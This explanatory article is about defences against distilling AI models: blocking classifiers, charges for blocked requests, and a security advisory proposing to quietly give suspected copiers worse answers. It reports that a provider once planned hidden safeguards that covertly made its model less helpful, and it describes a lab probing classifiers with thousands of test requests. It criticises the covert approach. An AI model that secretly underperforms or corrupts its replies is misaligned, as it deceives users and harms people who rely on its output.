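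Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude responds, including distillation cases. The charges apply in categories where the company records a false positive rate below 0.1%. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive for a distiller, but some honest customers also pay for answers they never receive.

The company admits it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the full set of protections, and doesn't know how long the improvement will last. The detectors that Nasr's team tested had also looked strong before anyone adapted attacks to them. The restrictions on reasoning blocks may last longer than the classifiers, because the API checks whether the context matches rather than judging what a request means. None of these measures prevents a distiller from buying ordinary answers through accounts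 that look genuine.

### Secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers

When a provider blocks a request, the sender knows. The joint advisory that US security agencies issued in September instead recommends quietly degrading the answers given to users suspected of copying the model.

This helps the provider because a visible refusal helps an attacker find out what works. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, most of which failed, and then based a larger campaign on those that succeeded. If the failures had looked like ordinary answers, the lab would have had to check the quality of every answer. Any bad answers it missed would have gone into its training data and perhaps made its model worse.

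Anthropic had already tried a hidden measure of this kind for another purpose. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card that Anthropic published in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card describes safeguards, hidden from the user, that make Claude less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

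Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Anthropic dropped the policy after what he calls widespread outrage from researchers. In the same system card, Anthropic said its measures against distillation would be visible to users, so Willison wasn't criticising those. His objection still applies to the agencies' proposal, because the person who gets the worse answer can't tell that it is worse.

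The difference between openly blocking a request and secretly returning a weaker answer matters most when the provider's suspicion is wrong. A programmer can respond to an open block by rephrasing the request, complaining or using another model, but may unknowingly put secretly weakened code into a product that other people rely on. Secrecy also removes one way for the provider to discover its mistakes, because users can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and its false positive rate might rise for months without any complaints.

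Secretly degrading answers would harm some people who aren't the provider's customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot both forwarded their own users' requests to Claude. If Anthropic had degraded its answers, it would have made the training data worse, but it would also have harmed the users who had asked in good faith.

If a provider sometimes degraded answers on purpose when it suspected distillation, even honest customers who never triggered the measure would have reason to worry. Models make mistakes anyway, so a customer who knows about this can't tell a deliberate failure from an ordinary one. A company choosing a model for medical or engineering work would have to consider whether its own specialised questions might look like distillation.

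A provider that is nearly certain an account belongs to a copier can ban it, which stops the extraction without deceiving anyone. Secretly degrading the output would do more damage to the copier's model, but the weaker the provider's evidence, the more honest customers it would deceive. A provider can avoid deceiving them by withholding the reasoning from everyone and saying so. The method that Ma and colleagues tested, which rewrites the reasoning but keeps the answer correct, is a possible compromise. A provider could tell every customer that it rewrites the reasoning, but not how.
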